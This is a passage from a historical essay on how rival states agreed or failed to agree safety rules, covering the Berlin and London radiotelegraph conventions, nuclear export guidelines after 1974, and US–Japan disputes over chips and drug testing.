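In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a liner with German radio equipment. According to Waterbury, operators at the Marconi station near the Isle of Wight began to communicate with the ship, but refused to take a message when they discovered that its equipment was German. Other accounts place the refusal on the American coast. The emperor then called an international conference.

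Military advantage was at stake as well as the prince's dignity. The Royal Navy had adopted Marconi's system, while the German navy, army and post office used Telefunken, which combined the main German makers. Sir Edward Sassoon, an opposition MP, said in the same debate as Gwynn that the Admiralty had admitted that Marconi's organisation would give Britain a great advantage in an emergency. Officials in Berlin could draw the same conclusion, and Britain already dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables.

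The danger to ships was real, though it is hard to say how large. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) quotes an American admiral's complaints about two incidents. In one, the steamer *Vaterland* refused information to a government vessel searching for an abandoned ship that others might hit. In the other, a Marconi station jammed a storm-damaged government vessel trying to report its losses. Neither complaint mentions a death. Sassoon insisted that Marconi's operators had instructions to accept distress signals if they believed them to be genuine, which left the judgement to the operator.

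### Two conferences in Berlin

Delegates from nine governments, counting Austria and Hungary separately, met in August 1903. Their minutes, published in English as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), show that the German chairman, Reinhold Sydow, said openly that his first aim was to prevent one system from gaining a monopoly and his second was to stop stations from interfering with each other. The German programme listed special treatment for ships in distress among its "subsidiary questions".

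J. C. Lamb of the British Post Office suggested a narrower rule. Every station would communicate with ships in distress and with warships of all nations, but a company that had to handle ordinary messages from a rival's customers would be paid extra for them. Italy, which had a fourteen-year contract with Marconi, favoured an indemnity. These were side payments of the sort Grieco described, and Waterbury records that the other governments rejected both. An Italian naval officer, Luigi Solari, proposed that everyone adopt the single best system for the time being. He said he had no fixed preference but doubted that any other system could match Marconi's results.

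Seven delegations backed a draft that required shore stations to accept messages from any ship. It also required radio stations to give priority to calls for help unless this was practically impossible. Britain entered a general reservation. In a declaration that Howeth reprints, Italy explained that it had promised Marconi to keep the details of his installations secret.

The draft did not require ships to exchange messages with other ships. The German and American delegates both thought such a rule would be too hard to enforce on the high seas, and the Americans advised against it.

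The second conference opened in October 1906, after British and French requests for delay and a war between Russia and Japan. Twenty-seven countries attended. The rule for shore stations passed unchanged. The Americans had by then changed their minds, and they proposed the same rule between ships. Tower (1906) reported in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* that the chief British delegate promised to fight the Americans "tooth and nail". Britain later offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property, and Germany suggested extending it to messages about navigation. The Americans refused both compromises.

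They had a practical reason as well as a principled one. A report of an abandoned ship ahead may prevent an emergency, but it is not a distress call. American officials later argued that under a rule limited to emergencies, the operator who received a message would still decide whether it was urgent.

The American proposal won a large majority, and Britain nearly left the conference. To keep Britain in, the conference moved the rule into a supplementary agreement that governments could decline to sign. The Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907) gives the terms.

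| Duty | Who accepted it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer distress calls, with absolute priority** | All 27 signatories | None, even for naval and military stations |
| **Avoid interfering with other stations** | All 27 | Only "as far as possible", but military stations included |
| **Exchange messages between ship and shore, whatever the equipment** | All 27 | A government could exempt chosen shore stations if it opened others nearby that complied; 18 countries gave up this right |
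| **Exchange messages between ships, whatever the equipment** | 21 | Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign |

Naval and military stations were otherwise unrestricted. Any station could also have additional secret equipment, and any government could leave at a year's notice. Britain had therefore fully accepted the duty to answer ships in distress. The rule it declined covered all other messages between ships, including warnings.

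### Britain ratifies

The British government still had to overcome the convention's critics at home. A select committee of the House of Commons heard eighteen witnesses in 1907 and recommended ratification, but a substantial minority dissented. Sassoon, a committee member, then forced a debate, recorded in Hansard (1907). He found it "passing strange" that a great maritime country had given way to "the instigation of a foreign Power", and asked why Britain should barter away a national asset. Gwynn believed that the convention's only purpose was to break up the Marconi company. This is the third step in the chain from the first section, in which politicians see a safety rule as a rival's trick.

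The government did not take that step. Richard Haldane, the war secretary, told the House that both armed services, the government's defence committee, the Post Office and Lloyd's supported the convention. Only a few years earlier, Lloyd's own stations had refused to answer ships with rival equipment. Haldane defended the convention on humanitarian grounds, but he also said that the plan would be useful in war.

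The Admiralty had got what it wanted in the negotiations. Its stations were exempt from the convention except for the duties on distress and interference. The regulations, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909), also kept public shore stations off wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which left that band clear for the navy. The select committee expected the convention to encourage British merchant ships to install radio, giving the Admiralty a larger network to take over in an emergency. The critics and the government therefore both argued from naval advantage but disagreed about which policy would provide it.

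Haldane also answered the complaint about Marconi's rights by pointing out that, when the company negotiated its licence in August 1904, the Post Office had made it promise to accept messages from other systems if Britain joined such a convention. That promise is hard to reconcile with the position of the British delegates in Berlin, who had claimed that contracts with Marconi prevented them from accepting the rule in full. Perhaps other contracts were the obstacle, or perhaps the delegates found the contracts useful in bargaining.

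The House rejected Sassoon's motion. Britain deposited its ratification on 30 June 1908, the day before the convention took effect. By then the naval race was well under way. In 1906 Britain had launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, and in spring 1908 Germany had passed a law to build large warships faster.

The United States, which had fought hardest for the rule, failed to ratify it that year. John Griggs, a former attorney general who now ran Marconi's American company, led the opposition before a Senate committee. He complained of a forced partnership to which Marconi contributed everything and German manufacturers nothing. This was an argument about relative gains, but a company made it to protect its profits, and the government departments responsible for radio all disagreed with him. According to Howeth, the senators shelved the treaty because of commercial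 opposition. The delay is therefore better evidence of the power of domestic firms than of the harm done by a race between states.

### From the *Titanic* to the war

Accidents did much to expand an agreement on who must answer radio messages into rules on who must listen for them. When the liner *Republic* was sinking off Massachusetts after a collision in January 1909, its radio operator summoned help that saved nearly everyone on board. The following year Congress required large passenger ships to carry radio equipment from suppliers that agreed to exchange messages with other systems. American law thus imposed much of the Berlin rule before the Senate had approved the treaty.

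The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, and about 1,500 people died. The Senate had finally approved the Berlin convention in early April, before the ship sailed. The conference that met in London that June was also planned before the sinking, because the delegates in Berlin had agreed in 1906 to meet there next. On the night of the sinking, the *Californian* was closer than the ship that rescued the survivors, but it missed the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed. Rival equipment did not cause this failure, the most notorious of the night, since the *Californian* had a Marconi set like the *Titanic*'s.

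The disaster changed the mood. *The International Conference* (1912), an article in the Marconi company's magazine, *The Marconigraph*, said that discussion of radio's part in maritime disasters had greatly increased public interest in the meeting. Britain signed the London convention of July 1912, which made the American rule of 1906 general. Its third article (UK Treaty Series, 1913) required each ship station to exchange messages with any other, whatever system either used. The new regulations also addressed the *Californian*'s failure by setting hours when different classes of ship had to listen for calls.

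It is hard to say how much of Britain's change of position was due to the *Titanic*. Marconi and Telefunken had set up a joint company in 1911 to run radio on German merchant ships, so the commercial quarrel behind the British refusal had already eased considerably. The disaster probably made the refusal indefensible when Britain already had little to gain from it.

The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which thirteen countries signed in London in January 1914, went further. It required merchant ships with fifty or more people on board to carry radio on international voyages, with some exceptions, and it obliged captains to help ships in distress. It also covered lifeboats, watertight compartments and a North Atlantic ice patrol. Britain and Germany both signed about six months before they went to war.

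The safety convention was due to take effect in July 1915 but never did so as planned, although some governments adopted parts of it in their own laws. The radio convention lasted until governments replaced it in 1927, but it offered little protection in wartime because its members had kept the right to censor messages and suspend their services. Merchant captains now had reason to keep their radios silent, because a transmission could reveal their position to a submarine. The countries agreed on a new version of the safety convention in 1929, and Germany again signed.

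### Why Britain could agree

The rule protected British ships as much as anyone's, because Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet and any of its ships might one day need an answer from a foreign station. Staying out of the convention would also have put Britain at a disadvantage, since members could set their own terms for messages from outside stations. For Marconi's company, refusing a rival's customers was profitable whatever the rival did, at least while its network was the largest. But Britain could expect to do better inside the convention once most other countries had joined, which is how a trust dilemma, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, can end well.

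Cheating was also fairly easy to notice. A captain whose calls went unanswered knew it at once, and he could complain to his government with a date and a position. The doubts of 1903 were still partly justified, since an operator could blame interference or say that he had heard nothing. The convention also permitted systems that could not communicate with others, unless the sole purpose of that design was to block communication. But governments licensed the shore stations, so they could act on repeated complaints without inspecting anything secret.

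The exemptions probably mattered most to the British government. It could reserve some shore stations for Marconi traffic, postpone any commitment on ordinary messages between ships, and withdraw with a year's notice. In 1907 Sydney Buxton, the minister responsible for the post office, told colonial leaders that the Admiralty had secured all the amendments it required. The agreement removed the navy's reasons to object but still required it to answer ships in distress.

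Much of the evidence supports Gwynn's suspicion about German motives. Codding (1952), in *International Telecommunication Union*, a history of the body that now oversees international radio rules, judges that Sydow aimed his opening speech directly at the Marconi company. Telefunken stood to gain from an open network. But Germany put Marconi's monopoly first and distress among the minor questions, so safety would have been a poor disguise. The Americans, who had no national radio champion to protect, pressed the humanitarian argument much harder. France and Russia also opposed the monopoly, and French makers competed with Telefunken.

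A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and British officials seem to have judged this one by its likely effects on their ships and their navy. They could do so because it did not affect the contest in battleships. The case is therefore weak evidence about rules that would limit or expose the capability two governments are racing to develop.

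## Nuclear exports, 1974 to 1992: sellers competing on weak safeguards

The radio convention required little of the navies racing to build battleships. Rules on nuclear exports were harder to agree on because the goods themselves could help a buyer make a bomb. After India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, exporting governments from both sides of the Cold War began to negotiate common rules. The Soviet Union was one of the easier partners, and most of the difficulty came from Western allies competing for reactor orders.

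### Reactors and "sweeteners"

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share than natural uranium of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, reactor fuel around 3 percent and a typical bomb about 90 percent. An enrichment plant that can make fuel may therefore be able to make bomb material too. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms in the fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant extracts the plutonium from spent fuel for use in reactors or weapons. A country that buys a reactor and imports its fuel has neither material in a form it can use for a bomb. Exporters therefore called enrichment and reprocessing plants "sensitive".

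Safeguards are the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections and accounting of nuclear material. Inspectors check an operator's records against what they can measure to detect missing material, but they can't prevent theft or diversion. As Gall (1976) explained in *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all*, the agency was short of money and staff, and could respond to a violation only by reporting it to the UN Security Council.

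The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activity. Countries that stayed out, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, had to accept only the safeguards their suppliers demanded. France, a major supplier, had also stayed out.

Suppliers badly needed orders. Gall reports that manufacturers sold many early reactors at a loss, with help from their governments. West Germany gave Argentina a five-year interest-free loan to secure a sale for Siemens, and France lent Spain 90 percent of the cost of a reactor. In 1975 American utilities ordered only seven nuclear plants, while customers elsewhere ordered eighteen. Hilfrich (2014) reports in *Roots of animosity* that Peter Hermes, West Germany's chief negotiator with Brazil, said home demand provided only 40 percent of his country's nuclear business.

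### The Brazilian order

Brazil bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse in 1971. In the summer of 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which fuelled most reactors outside the communist countries, ran out of enrichment capacity. It stopped signing new fuel contracts and made some existing ones conditional, including Brazil's. This gave the Brazilian government, which already wanted its own enrichment plant, a strong argument for building one.

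American firms tried to meet the demand. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020) describes an offer from Bechtel in early 1975 that combined reactors with an enrichment plant, and a similar one from Westinghouse. The State Department ruled out any transfer of the technology, in particular because Brazil had not signed the NPT.

West Germany signed its own agreement with Brazil that June. It covered up to eight reactors and plants for enrichment and reprocessing, and was worth about 12 billion marks, the largest export deal in the country's history. German officials had told American negotiators that Brazil would not buy the reactors without the sensitive plants. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* records the Americans' reply that such a sale could push other suppliers to offer the same technology as a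 "sweetener".

Bonn did withhold centrifuges, the enrichment technology that Brazil wanted, and offered an unproven method called the jet nozzle instead. Patti and Spektor attribute this to West German caution and American pressure, while Bandarra's *From Bonn with love* (2021) emphasises a veto by Britain and the Netherlands, which shared the centrifuge technology with West Germany through the Urenco consortium. German officials thought the nozzle was of little use for weapons, but South African scientists later adapted it to make weapons-grade uranium.

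West Germany also persuaded Brazil to accept safeguards on any plant that used German know-how, even one that Brazil built itself. This went beyond what the IAEA required, although Gall wrote that nobody seemed to know how inspectors would apply the rule. So West Germany won the order more by offering plants that inspection might not be able to make safe than by relaxing inspection.

In March 1975 Fred Iklé, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked Bonn to delay the deal until suppliers had agreed on common rules. The German reply, summarised in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, cited "the legitimate interests of our nuclear industry". Hermes feared that West Germany would lose the order "without contributing to the cause of non-proliferation in any way", because the Americans might take it instead. Henry Kissinger,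 the American secretary of state, also feared that if the German deal collapsed, "Paris would step in".

Hermes's suspicion clearly illustrates the third step in the chain, in which officials take a safety proposal for a rival's trick. But it probably wasn't the main reason for the sale. Hilfrich found that Hellmuth Roth, a disarmament specialist in the West German foreign ministry, had raised the same objections as the Americans. Roth called it a "self-delusion" to claim that the agreement was compatible with non-proliferation. His superiors left his memorandum unaddressed for months and then shelved it. Bandarra argues that the government acted mostly for domestic reasons, to create jobs, win industry's support and strengthen the coalition. A year after this agreement, the government signed a very similar one with Iran, according to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance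 to Iran*.

President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, tried to stop the sale to Brazil. His officials suggested that the United States could guarantee Brazil's fuel so it would not need sensitive plants. The proposal failed. Brazil's foreign minister thought it would leave his country permanently dependent, and the events of 1974 had shown that American fuel contracts might be unreliable. The agreement survived Carter's opposition, but by 2020 it had produced only one working power station, and the jet nozzle had still not proved commercially viable.

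### The French plants

France planned to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea gave up its purchase in early 1976 under American pressure, and Cleary's *Persuading countries to forgo nuclear fuel making* includes this among its cases of American intervention. Pakistan kept its deal for longer. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* summarises Kissinger's objection to that sale and the March 1976 reply from the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, who said the sale was in keeping with the principles suppliers had agreed in London the year before. His claim was reasonable, since those principles called for restraint in selling such plants but did not prohibit the sales.

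*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British government files, reports that France eventually agreed to cancel the deal and told Pakistan so in March 1977. In both cases, American pressure on particular governments stopped a deal that the common rules could not stop.

### The secret meetings in London

India had made the plutonium for its explosion in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, and no safeguards applied to it. Kissinger, who did not want the United States to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", decided to address the problem with other exporters. He chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany met in London in April 1975.

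France was the hardest to bring in. An American report from two months before the Indian test, included in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), warned that suppliers might ignore common rules if they expected France to undercut them by selling without safeguards. West Germany would attend only if all the key suppliers did. This looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, since several governments would accept restrictions if their competitors did too. This condition also let the most reluctant supplier set the standard. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, sent to Kissinger after the first meeting, said that the others would not accept stricter conditions than France would.

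French officials feared that poorer countries would see them as members of a cartel. But France had reasons to take part. Kissinger's advisers thought that France would not want new nuclear powers to dilute its status, or new enrichment plants to compete with those it had invested in. France depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing worried more about the spread of weapons than his predecessors had. French officials also told the British that they would accept common rules so that suppliers could not seek a commercial advantage by setting weaker ones. Kissinger then met three French conditions: decisions would need consensus, they would not affect contracts already signed, and the meetings would be confidential.

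The Soviet Union had less to lose, because it was not yet a major nuclear exporter. It had co-sponsored the NPT, partly to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and it disliked the Brazilian deal. In 1977 it joined Britain in proposing that suppliers require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activity. Most delegations supported the draft but France did not, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023).

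The two superpowers could work together on this because the rules covered only exports to countries without nuclear weapons and did not limit either side's arsenal. Britain explicitly aimed to protect its own status as a nuclear power in the talks. The Admiralty had similarly accepted the radio convention once its own stations were largely exempt.

### What the guidelines covered

The suppliers agreed on most of the text of their guidelines in November 1975, and the IAEA published it in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments. The group, now known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, presented the guidelines as common policies for each government to apply, with no force in international law. The table compares them with the rules the group adopted in 1992.

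| | Guidelines published in 1978 | After the 1992 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise not to make nuclear explosives** | Required | Required |
| **Safeguards on the exported items** | Required | Required |
| **Safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activity** | Not required | Required for significant new exports, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts |
| **Enrichment and reprocessing plants** | Suppliers should show restraint; enrichment above 20 percent needs the supplier's consent | Still only restraint |
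| **Dual-use goods, with both nuclear and ordinary uses** | Not covered | A separate list and guidelines |
| **Continuing cooperation** | Consultation on sensitive cases, but no fixed schedule of meetings | At least one meeting a year, and notice to other members of refused sales |

Without a rule requiring full-scope safeguards, a buyer could open an imported reactor to inspectors while running another plant that no inspector ever saw. Canada pressed hard for such a rule, but France replied that it would impose the NPT on countries that, like France, had refused to sign it. In the summer of 1975 British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and thought that two more would follow if France agreed. By 1977 the United States was pressing for the rule too, but West Germany had joined France in opposing it.

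### From 1977 to the Iraqi shock

The full group met in September 1977 and then not again until 1991. France argued that another meeting would alarm developing countries and probably achieve little. The Carter administration, which cared most about reprocessing, had turned its attention to an international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of its non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that this had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

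Pakistan, meanwhile, was pursuing enrichment with centrifuge designs from Urenco, which the engineer A. Q. Khan had provided. Its agents were buying parts in Europe, many of them dual-use goods such as inverters, which control the electricity supply to motors. Lifts use inverters, but certain high-frequency models can also drive centrifuges. British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters. An official in the trade department worried about how export controls would affect ordinary business. Officials did not decide to impose controls until October 1978, and by that year Pakistan had working centrifuges.

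Britain then approached other possible suppliers one at a time. According to Stewart, it avoided the group because France preferred informal contacts and because British officials feared that the Soviet Union might exploit the dispute to draw Pakistan closer. That fear fits the fourth step in the chain, in which governments withhold information that a rule depends on because a rival might use it. The superpowers' rivalry did not prevent a common list, but it made Britain less willing to discuss a live case. Stewart does not consider Cold War politics a major barrier overall and mainly blames the dispute with France. He thinks the group would probably have coordinated controls on dual-use goods if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but its members had never seriously discussed such controls in the 1970s.

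The members met again in The Hague in March 1991, shortly after the Gulf War. The exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear programme gave them a strong reason to tighten controls, and within about a year they agreed on rules for dual-use goods. In April 1992, in Warsaw, they also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

Iraq explains the first change better than the second. As a member of the NPT, it had already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activity, but it had hidden part of its programme from inspectors. A rule that exporters must require full-scope safeguards would not have caught it. The second change owed more to France, which decided in 1991 to join the NPT and so dropped its old objection. The United States, Germany and several others already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies, so a common rule required little change from them and stopped competitors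 from undercutting them.

### A safety rule or a cartel?

Critics in developing countries saw the group as a club of rich states that withheld technology from poorer ones. The NPT had promised its members "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Yet the suppliers met in secret and exempted the nuclear powers from their guidelines. In 1975 they discussed inviting customer countries but did not decide to do so. They published the guidelines partly to dispel talk of a secret cartel. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, whose government had a 12-billion-mark order to defend, called American policy "technological colonialism".

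The Americans did not deny that they were discriminating. Warren Christopher, a senior State Department official, told the Germans that the United States would accept discrimination if it prevented a nuclear catastrophe. Iklé questioned whether buyers needed the sensitive plants, since the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation. Defenders could also point out that the restrictions had hurt American firms, since Westinghouse and Bechtel could not offer Brazil what it wanted.

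That is good evidence against a simple commercial plot, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive. If no supplier could offer sweeteners, buyers would choose reactors on price and reputation, which would favour Westinghouse, the world's largest manufacturer. A government could have recommended the same rule to improve safety or to help its own exporters. The critics were right that the rule denied them technology, which was its purpose. The denial was easier to justify where a buyer could rely on imported fuel, but after 1974 the United States was poorly placed to promise a reliable supply. Chinese officials have similarly accused the United States of denying them technology through its controls on AI chips.

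The group's treatment of India gave critics a stronger argument. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from the full-scope rule, although India had never signed the NPT and its nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Washington wanted India as a strategic partner, and several members hoped to sell it reactors. Supporters replied that India had a good record of not sharing its nuclear technology, had promised to continue its moratorium on tests, and would open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors. The exemption probably did increase the number of reactors under inspection. But it also let India import reactors and fuel while keeping its military plants closed to inspectors, which the group's rules did not allow for Brazil or any other country without a recognised right to nuclear weapons.

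## Chips and medicines: two outcomes among the same rivals, 1985 to 1999

Nuclear exports raised the danger of new bombs from the start, but the dispute between the United States and Japan over computer chips began as a trade quarrel between allies. Within two years, some American officials were treating it as a matter of national security. The two countries also disagreed over trade in medicines, yet in 1990 their regulators and drug companies joined Europe's to write common rules for testing drugs.

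### The chip dispute

The quarrel was mainly about DRAMs, standard memory chips that hold data while a computer is working. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, reports that the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 percent to about 75 percent. American officials were slow to worry. In a longer version of his account, Irwin writes that the trade representative, Robert Strauss, reportedly replied "So?" when chip executives travelled to Washington in the late 1970s to warn him that "the Japanese are coming".

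The executives got a better hearing in 1985. Computer sales had slipped, the price of a common DRAM had dropped from about $3.00 to $0.75 in little more than a year, and all but two of the American companies that sold DRAMs to other firms were leaving the market. In June the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip makers' lobby, petitioned the government under section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices. The SIA inferred that Japan was keeping American firms out, because they made 83 percent of chip sales at home and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan.

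Irwin, who joined the staff of the president's economic advisers the following year, finds the evidence circumstantial. Japan had removed most of its formal barriers in 1975. Its big electronics companies made many of their own chips, as IBM did. Excluding those chips, foreign firms already had nearly 20 percent of the Japanese market. About three-quarters of the revenue American chip companies lost in 1985 was due to weaker demand, and the rest to lost market share.

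Several companies also accused Japanese firms of dumping, which here meant selling chips for less than the American government's estimate of a fair price. The Commerce Department, unusually, opened a case itself, and preliminary findings implied duties of up to 188 percent on one type of chip. To avoid such duties, Japan signed an agreement in September 1986, promising to stop dumping in the United States and to encourage Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. In a secret letter, the Japanese government also recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, up from 8.5 percent at the time. American officials treated the letter as a commitment, while Japan denied that it had guaranteed anything.

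Japan's trade ministry, MITI, struggled to keep the bargain because it had no legal power to set companies' prices or choose their suppliers. It pressed them to cut output, but cheap chips still reached other Asian markets. The CIA lured sales agents of one Japanese company into selling below the agreed price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators then confronted Japan with the invoices. In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. By November he had lifted the tariffs imposed for dumping, which covered $135 million of goods. Tariffs on the other $165 million, imposed for slow progress on market share, stayed in place until the two governments revised the agreement in 1991.

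The foreign share of the Japanese market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. But the agreement also enriched the Japanese companies it was meant to restrain, because MITI's limits on output raised prices. Those companies reportedly earned $1.2 billion from one type of DRAM in 1988 alone. American computer manufacturers, who paid the higher prices, organised against the dumping rules and got them dropped in 1991.

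### From trade to defence

The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), written by a panel of Pentagon advisers, made the fullest case that chips were a security problem. The panel reasoned that American forces relied on superior technology to beat larger armies, that this superiority came from electronics, and that electronics depended on advanced chips. A country could lead in chips only by making them in large numbers for commercial customers, and Japan was taking that business. The Pentagon bought less than a tenth of the world's chips by value, so its orders alone could not sustain an industry. The panel also thought a six-month lag in DRAMs could be decisive, which comes close to a belief in a large winner's advantage.

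The panel's military concern, however, was the Soviet Union, which might get the technology more easily if production moved abroad. The panel did not treat Japan as an enemy. Its chairman, Norman Augustine, wrote that blaming the behaviour of foreign competitors would be "a gross oversimplification". The panel put more weight on American companies' lower investment and short-term research. It recommended that the Pentagon spend about $200 million a year on a manufacturing consortium.

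Other officials were more suspicious of Japan. In October 1986 Fujitsu had announced that it would pay $200 million for Fairchild Semiconductor, a struggling Californian company whose former employees had founded Intel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987), Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, attacked the sale as a threat to national security. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, feared that the United States could "lose the technology race by default".

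The evidence that the sale threatened national security was mixed. The National Security Agency relied on Cray supercomputers, and Cray bought an essential type of chip from both Fujitsu and Fairchild. The sale would have left Cray more dependent on Fujitsu, which also made supercomputers. But Fairchild did no classified work directly and was not the sole supplier to any defence contractor. Nobody had opposed its sale to a French-controlled company in 1979. One Pentagon official called the security issue "a red herring", and another, Richard Armitage, argued that Fujitsu could bring Fairchild new technology that American forces could use.

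Fujitsu abandoned its bid for Fairchild in March 1987, five days after Baldrige told reporters he opposed it. National Semiconductor, whose chief executive had objected to the sale, then bought Fairchild for about half what Fujitsu had offered.

The government had found no legal way to block the purchase. In 1988 Congress created one with the Exon-Florio provision, which lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. In *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*, Jackson (2013) explains that the original draft also covered "essential commerce". The Reagan administration objected that this would add a strong economic component to national security, and Congress removed the term.

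Presidents rarely used the new power. GAO's *Foreign Investment* (1992), testimony from Congress's auditors, reports that presidents had blocked only one of more than 700 investments reviewed by June 1992, a purchase by a Chinese state company. When the French company Matra wanted to buy three divisions of Fairchild Industries, an aerospace firm, the president accepted its plan for controlling exports as an adequate safeguard, according to Fitzwater's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Proposed Foreign Acquisition*.

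In August 1987 American companies also founded Sematech, the consortium that the Pentagon's advisers wanted, to improve chip manufacturing. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) describes a plan for the federal government to contribute $100 million a year for five years and for members to pay at least half of the budget. The National Academies put the eventual federal total at about $850 million. MITI had organised a similar programme in the late 1970s, worth $200 million over four years, and the SIA had called such support unfair. Yet in 1986 the American government spent about ten times as much on chip research as Japan's did, though mostly for defence. Each country could regard its own programme as catching up and the other's as an attack, much as Jervis described states doing with armies.

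GAO expected Sematech to help American firms match Japan in manufacturing equipment by the end of 1992, although Japanese firms would still have lower costs because fewer of their chips were faulty. Sematech's attempt to rely only on American suppliers went badly. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* describes a $75 million investment in GCA, an equipment maker that later closed, as perhaps the consortium's biggest failure. Sematech's members were also forming partnerships with foreign rivals. By 1992 IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba and the German company Siemens, and Advanced Micro Devices was working with Fujitsu.

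### How far the chip dispute went

The chip dispute went part of the way along the chain from an economic lead to a refused safety rule.

| Step | What happened between the United States and Japan |
|---|---|
| **Officials read an economic lead as power** | Yes, at the Commerce Department, the trade representative's office and in part of the Pentagon |
| **They read the rival's industrial policy as hostile** | Some did, but most of the administration's economists disagreed |
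| **They see a safety rule as a handicap or a trick** | No, because nobody had proposed one |
| **They hold back information** | Partly: Sematech was for American firms, but its members shared technology with Japanese partners |
| **The rival takes offence and does the same** | No; Japan gave in to most of the American demands |

The alliance probably did much to stop the dispute from escalating. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan, and a group at the Pentagon wanted to keep buying cheap Japanese components from a strategic ally. Armitage was also seeking Japanese technology for Reagan's missile defence programme. Security was therefore an argument for leaving Japanese companies alone as well as for keeping them out. White House economists were as sceptical of the industry's case as Krugman later was of competitiveness in general.

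Commercial distress explains the timing better than belief in a race does. Irwin shows that chip companies demanded help during the slumps of 1981–82 and 1985–86 and lost interest in between, when they were busy filling orders. The administration became more receptive in 1985 largely because the trade deficit had grown and Congress was threatening to act. Talk of national security grew loudest after the petition and the agreement, so it can't have caused either, though it may well have helped to defeat Fujitsu's bid.

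### Common tests for medicines

Medicines were part of the same trade dispute. Irwin notes that American negotiators began talks in the mid-1980s to get Japan to buy more pharmaceuticals, along with telecommunications equipment and forest products. Testing rules were one obstacle, because Japanese regulators often wanted companies to repeat human trials on Japanese patients.

Governments had tightened drug testing after learning in the early 1960s that the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects. But each wrote its own rules, so a company that had satisfied one regulator might have to repeat a study for another that required a longer trial or a different method.

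In April 1990 six organisations met in Brussels and founded the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). Three were regulators: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission and Japan's Ministry of Health and Welfare. The other three were the drug companies' associations from the same places. The World Health Organization attended as an observer, and the international federation of drug manufacturers provided the secretariat.

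ICH writes its guidelines in five steps:

1. Experts from the regulators and the companies agree on a technical text.
2. The governing committee approves the text as a draft.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft at home and collects comments.
4. The regulators adopt a final version, without a vote for the companies.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect under its own law.

One guideline covered how long a company must give a new drug to animals before selling it for long-term use. At ICH's first conference, in 1991, the parties agreed to shorten the longest general toxicity study in rodents from twelve months to six, because they judged that the last six months seldom revealed anything important. They still disagreed about larger animals, usually dogs, for which Europe accepted six months and the FDA often wanted twelve.

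Regulators from the three regions then pooled their records and looked for harmful effects that had appeared at twelve months but not at six. They found some, and concluded that nine months would usually be long enough. ICH released a draft in July 1997, and the regulators adopted it in September 1998. The FDA published its version in June 1999, with a note that some drugs might need longer studies and others shorter ones. Europe continued to accept six-month studies, but a company could now expect a single nine-month study to satisfy all three regulators in most cases. A company that would previously have run separate six-month and twelve-month studies saved one group of dogs and half of the total dosing time.

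A guideline adopted in February 1998 addressed the repetition of human trials. It let a regulator that doubted whether foreign results applied to its own population ask for a "bridging" study, a smaller trial to check whether the dose and effects carried over. Japan could therefore accept most of a foreign company's evidence while keeping the right to question it.

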